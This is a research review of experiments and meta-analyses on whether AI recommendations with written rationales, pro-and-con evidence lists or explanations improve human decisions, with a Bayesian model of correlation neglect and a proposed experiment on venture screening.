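A full debate takes too long for someone with hundreds of applications to screen. The MIT Solve researchers have suggested a lighter version, in which the AI lists reasons for and against an application. Similarly, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against each possible diagnosis of a skin lesion.

The skin tool follows the "evaluative AI" approach proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* The person chooses a hypothesis to explore, and the system supplies evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending anything. This removes the answer that people might otherwise accept without thinking.

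Two experiments got different results on whether showing people evidence for and against each hypothesis improves their decisions. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with this evidence than with a recommendation. They also relied less on the AI, though under-reliance increased slightly. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the evidence slowed people down without improving their decisions, and many looked at it only superficially.

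Mentioning an alternative doesn't make people less likely to follow wrong advice if the explanation still argues for the AI's choice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's answer was better than another one. People followed wrong advice about as often as with ordinary one-sided explanations. This was true even when they had answered first, perhaps because the explanation then argued directly against their answer.

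A single model that lists the arguments for both sides also lacks the incentive that a debate gives the second adviser, which wins by finding the passage that the first left out.

Lists can also create false balance, because readers may count the reasons instead of weighing them. Suppose a skin lesion shows one sign that is 9 times as common in melanoma as in harmless moles, and three signs that are each 1.5 times as common in harmless moles as in melanoma. The list has one reason for melanoma and three against. But if the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of melanoma by 9/(1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or about 2.7, which would raise a probability of 50% to 73%.

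The system that Le and colleagues tested gives each piece of evidence a weight. The standard weight is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their weights can be added, so a reader can see when one strong sign outweighs three weak ones. A system could estimate the weights for a skin lesion from past cases, but it is much harder to estimate how many times more common a vague business plan is among ventures that deserve to be rejected than among those that don't.

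## What separates the cases where rationales helped from those where they did not

The table lists experiments that compared showing people a recommendation and its rationale with showing them the recommendation alone. Changes are in percentage points. For questions with right answers, the adherence column covers only adherence to correct recommendations, so this column and the next together account for the change in accuracy.

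| Task | Who decided | AI accuracy | Could people check the rationale? | Adherence | Error recovery | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes, route drawn as a line | General participants | 80% | At a glance | – | Large rise | Up |
| Hard mazes, route in words | General participants | 80% | Slowly | – | No clear change | – |
| LSAT logic questions | General participants | 60% | Often | +26.7 | +20.0 | +24.0 |
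| Visual puzzles | General participants | – | With effort | – | – | −1.0 |
| Used-car prices | Non-professionals | 75% | No | +4.7 | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Income and student forecasts | General participants | 67–76% | No | Up | Probably down | No clear change |
| Chatbot answers to factual questions | General participants | 50% | Rarely | +11.0 | −4.6 | +3.2 |
| Claims with source passages one click away | General participants | 50% | Yes, in the passages | +3.3 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
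| Melanoma or harmless mole | Laypeople | 83% | Partly | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 |
| Skin rashes | Primary care doctors | 79% | Partly | – | About 0 | −8.1 |
| Tutors' praise | Tutors and laypeople | 80% | Partly | +3.4 | −6.6 | +1.4 |
| Ventures failed on subjective criteria | Staff, reviewers and students | Unknown | Partly | +11.5 | – | No gain |
| Ventures failed on objective criteria | Staff, reviewers and students | Unknown | Often | −3.3 | – | No gain |
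| Moral dilemma | General participants | No right answer | – | About −3 | – | – |

Decisions clearly improved on the LSAT questions and on the mazes with a drawn line, and probably improved a little on used cars. The other changes in the last column, including the doctors' 8-point loss, could be due to chance. Error recovery rose only on the LSAT questions and the mazes with a drawn line. In most of the other rows, people followed more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong.

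### The average over many experiments

A meta-analysis pools many experiments into one estimate. Because the experiments use different scales, the estimate is usually a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 is about one percentage point.

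*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons between AI predictions with explanations and predictions alone. Explanations had no detectable benefit, with an average effect of 0.07 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.30), though with only 999 observations a modest benefit or harm remains possible. The true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could help a lot on some tasks and do real harm on others, even though the average is near zero.

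A newer and larger meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), compared the same two conditions across 7,706 participants and found a small benefit, with an average effect of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). But the effect was larger in experiments with a higher risk of bias. It was 0.28 where Haag judged the risk to be high, 0.11 where there were some concerns, and 0.05 where the risk was low, which is indistinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15).

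Haag also found that results varied less than the earlier range suggests. Removing five outliers from the 68 results eliminated most of the variation that chance couldn't explain. Removing outliers always makes results look more alike, but this still suggests that most of these explanations had small effects, rather than large ones that cancelled out.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (Hedges' g, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggested that the field pay less attention to explanations.

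That advice goes further than the evidence. Much of the researchers' analysis compares experiments that used explanations with separate experiments that didn't, and the two groups may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The researchers say they had too few studies to test whether explanations work only with some kinds of AI.

Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and again fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But that gain includes the effect of the AI's recommendation, because the comparison is with people who had no AI. The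 researchers also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they call these results exploratory.

None of the four meta-analyses measures the effect of a language model's written rationale separately from that of its recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues finished their search for studies in early 2022, and Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis covers studies only up to mid-2023, before most experiments on these rationales existed. Haag included only older kinds of explanation, which listed the most important features, showed similar cases, or described changes that would have altered the prediction.

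The written rationales in the table are the closest substitute. Apart from the LSAT questions, the full accuracy figures for language-model rationales are mostly between 0 and 3 points, much like those for the older explanations. By a rough calculation, the LSAT gain is more than one standard deviation, well outside the range Schemmer and colleagues would have predicted. A written argument about a logic question may help people in a way that older explanations can't, or an experiment with 20 people per group may have overestimated the effect, or both could be true.

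Individual experiments also disagree, and averages don't explain why. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that an AI's predictions made people more accurate, but that adding explanations made no significant further difference. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that factory experts had a median error rate five times lower with explained predictions than with unexplained ones. Such differences have at least five possible causes: how much effort it takes to check the rationale, how persuasive fluent text is, how accurate the AI is, how often people initially disagreed with it, and whether its advice repeats evidence they already have.

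### Checking, persuasion and accuracy

Only the effort of checking predicts whether a rationale will help people catch more of an AI's errors. It explains the maze results well, because the line and the written directions described the same route, but only the line was easy to check. It also fits the factory result, since the experts could compare the AI's reasons with their own knowledge of the product.

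Ease of checking doesn't explain why about 70% of people accepted chatbot answers that visibly contradicted the chatbot's own explanations. People evidently also need a reason to start checking. The table's entries on checkability are also judgements made after the results were known, so the good fit with the LSAT questions is weaker evidence than it looks.

Fluent text could persuade people whether or not they check it. This explains why laypeople classifying moles followed both right and wrong diagnoses more often when given rationales. It doesn't explain why a fluent argument added nothing to the effect of the advice alone in the moral dilemma, or why the most rhetorical rationales for forecasts were no more persuasive than the neutral ones. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations led people to adopt more correct advice, but people overrode incorrect advice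 no less often. If the explanations had worked only by persuasion, people should also have overridden less of the incorrect advice.

The AI's accuracy determines whether following its advice more often improves decisions. In the mole task, the estimated net gain depended on the AI usually being right. But accuracy doesn't explain the LSAT result, where an AI that was right only 60% of the time produced the largest gain. Across the table, gains aren't generally larger with more accurate AIs.

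The person's own ability matters as well. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The same pattern appeared across Vaccaro and colleagues' 106 experiments. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though, because a person who overrides a much better adviser usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

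This suggests that the same rationale could help weak and strong decision-makers in different ways. People who would spot few fake reviews alone gain from being persuaded to follow the AI, while people who are already better than the AI at identifying birds gain mainly from explanations that expose its errors, and could do worse if persuaded to follow it.

### Room to change people's minds

If prior disagreement were all that mattered, every rationale would remove about the same share of the decisions that go against the AI. The published figures allow a rough test:

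| Task | Decisions against the AI, recommendation alone | With rationale | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 27.3% | 19.5% | 29% |
| Tutors' praise | 19.4% | 15.4% | 21% |
| Ventures failed on subjective criteria | 56.0% | 44.5% | 21% |
| Used-car prices | 32.6% | 28.5% | 13% |
| Claims with source passages | 45.9% | 42.2% | 8% |
| Ventures failed on objective criteria | 17.8% | 21.1% | −19% |

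The tutoring experiment and the subjective venture decisions fit well. The rationale's effect in points was nearly three times as large in venture screening, but it removed the same share of the disagreement.

Prior disagreement with the AI limits how far a rationale can move people toward it, but doesn't determine how far they move. For the claims with source passages, people declined to use the AI's verdict almost half the time, yet the rationale removed only 8% of these decisions. It may have had so little effect because people could read the evidence themselves. However, going "against the AI" here meant choosing to do more research, which isn't quite the same as disagreeing. Several of the estimated shares of decisions removed by rationales, including the negative one, also have wide margins of error.

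### Advice that repeats what people already know

An AI's advice can also mislead people when it rests on evidence they have already considered. Suppose a screener reads a venture's application, which has a vague budget and a strong letter from a partner. Vague budgets are three times as common among ventures that deserve rejection, and strong letters are four times as common among ventures that deserve to pass. If the screener starts at even odds, the odds that the venture deserves rejection are 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so the venture passes.

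An AI then recommends rejection because of the vague budget. The screener has already counted the budget, so the recommendation shouldn't change the odds. But a screener who treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 4, or 69%, and the venture fails the screening. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled how it affects people who use AI. The same six researchers later added trust to the model and tested it on data in Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In the model, a person and an AI each see some of the clues to a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each of them combines their clues into a score, which is positive if the evidence favours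 "yes" and negative if it favours "no". A person who completely neglects the overlap adds the scores:

combined score = own score + β × AI's score

Here β is the person's trust in the AI, and 1 means taking its score at face value. Let H and A measure how informative the person's and the AI's clues are. When the right answer is "yes", the combined score has an average of H + βA and a variance of

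2(H + β²A + 2βλA)

The last term is the cost of counting shared clues twice. Accuracy depends on the average divided by the square root of the variance. Comparing this ratio with the person's own shows that the advice makes the person less accurate when

A < H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

With full trust, this becomes A < H × (2λ − 1). If the person already has 90% of the AI's clues, advice does harm when the AI is less than 80% as informative as the person. For someone who is right 76% of the time alone, though, these formulas give only a small loss of accuracy, at most about 1 percentage point.

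A more informative AI adds enough new evidence to outweigh the harm from double counting the evidence it shares with the person. If the AI improves further, it eventually becomes more accurate alone than when paired with a person who ignores this overlap. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never lose accuracy by seeing the AI's advice.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on 315 people, who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or a small version of Llama. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI, although they gave its evidence only about 28.5% of the weight that a perfect reasoner would have given it. At that level of trust, even someone who completely ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and what they already knew would be harmed only if the overlap exceeded 86%. The researchers estimated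 the overlap at about 20% in maths, 4% in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning. They also found that people did not ignore it completely.

People's main mistake was therefore trusting a good AI too little. They scored 85.1% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. The harm from repeated evidence, which *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) presents as a key finding, is a mathematical result, and neither AI in this test made people less accurate.

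The model is also of little help in predicting how rationales affect decisions, because it assumes that a bare answer, a probability and a written explanation all give the person the same information. A rationale that mentions the vague budget might remind the screener that the AI has already taken it into account, or it might make the budget seem more damning. The model is compatible with both effects, and nobody has tested which happens.

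One of Kong and colleagues' results suggests that the content of the AI's text matters. They simulated a rule that settled disagreements between the person and the AI using only the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants, who could read what Llama had written. The researchers think people were judging Llama's reasoning.

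Rationales may not help when they repeat evidence people already have. Among the experiments on rationales, this explanation best fits the income and student forecasts, where GPT-4o mostly restated facts that people could already see. It doesn't explain why rationales helped a great deal on the LSAT questions, where people had all the information the AI had.

A defender of the model could reply that a clue can be a way of reasoning as well as a fact, so two readers of the same question may share few clues. The low overlap in physics supports this. But then researchers have to estimate the overlap from people's answers because they can't tell it from the task, which makes it hard to predict where a rationale will fail.

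### Factual and subjective criteria

Prior disagreement directly predicts the contrast at MIT Solve, because screeners disagreed with the AI's fail decisions about three times as often on subjective criteria as on objective ones. Under this explanation, the type of criterion itself makes no difference.

The other experiments somewhat support that view. Rationales for a chatbot's answers to factual questions removed the largest share of disagreement, and the argument about the moral dilemma removed none. If people were easier to persuade on subjective matters, the opposite would be more likely.

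If the effort of checking explains the difference, people who can check a factual rationale should accept more of the AI's correct rejections and fewer of its wrong ones, so the total number of rejections they accept might barely change. When they can't check a subjective rationale, they should accept more of both. The MIT Solve figures fit this explanation if the AI made enough factual errors and the screeners caught them, but the 2024 paper didn't count those errors.

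The remaining explanations don't predict the difference without further assumptions. Fluent text should persuade people about facts too, unless they rely on it more when they have no other basis for judging. The AI's accuracy affects whether following its advice improves decisions, but not how often people follow it.

If people neglect the overlap in repeated evidence, they give the AI the same weight however large the overlap is, so the type of criterion shouldn't matter. If they recognise it, they should rely on the AI more where the overlap is small, as it was in moral reasoning. This should hold for the recommendation as well as the rationale, but at MIT Solve the recommendation alone increased rejections by similar amounts on objective and subjective criteria (22.9 and 20.3 points).

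### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers would have to vary the type of criterion, checkability and prior disagreement separately. The first two can come apart, as these invented reasons for rejecting a venture show:

| | Reader can check the reason | Reader can't check the reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective criterion** | "There is no prototype: page 3 describes only a sketch." | "The venture had no paying customers in June." |
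| **Subjective criterion** | "The budget is too vague: one figure covers three years." | "The idea lacks the ambition of the best applications." |

The researchers would know from company records whether the venture had paying customers, but the application wouldn't mention it. The budget rationale cites a fact the reader can confirm but leaves them to judge whether the budget is good enough.

The researchers would first run a trial in which people see only the AI's recommendation. For each of the four combinations, they would then choose some applications on which people often rejected the recommendation and others on which they seldom did. New participants would see either the recommendation alone or the recommendation with its rationale. Using new participants matters because some applications will have shown high or low disagreement in the trial by luck.

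The researchers would tell both groups which criterion the venture had failed, so that only the rationale's more detailed reasoning differed between them. Each group would need to see both right and wrong recommendations for objective and subjective criteria. The researchers would take the correct answers from records for objective criteria, and from experts who never saw the AI's output for subjective ones. They could then measure how often people in each group corrected the AI's mistakes.

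If the type of criterion matters, rationales would have different effects on objective and subjective criteria even when checkability and prior disagreement were equal. If prior disagreement matters most, rationales would have a larger effect wherever people had often rejected the recommendation, including on questions of fact. If checking matters most, people would catch more errors only when the rationales were checkable, for both types of criterion. The researchers could also test the effect of repeated evidence by hiding one page of the application from half the participants and having the AI base its advice on that page.

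The number of applications would matter more than the number of people. With 20 applications for each of the eight combinations, the experiment would need 160, compared with the 28 that the AI failed at MIT Solve. If 40 people judged each application with the rationale and 40 without it, and each person made 20 decisions, the experiment would need 640 people. If the effect of a rationale typically varied by about 15 points from one application to another, the margin of error for the difference between objective and subjective criteria would be about 6 points. That would be small enough to detect a gap as large as the 14.8 points at MIT Solve, but perhaps not the gap of about 6 points that remained for experts after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each screener was.
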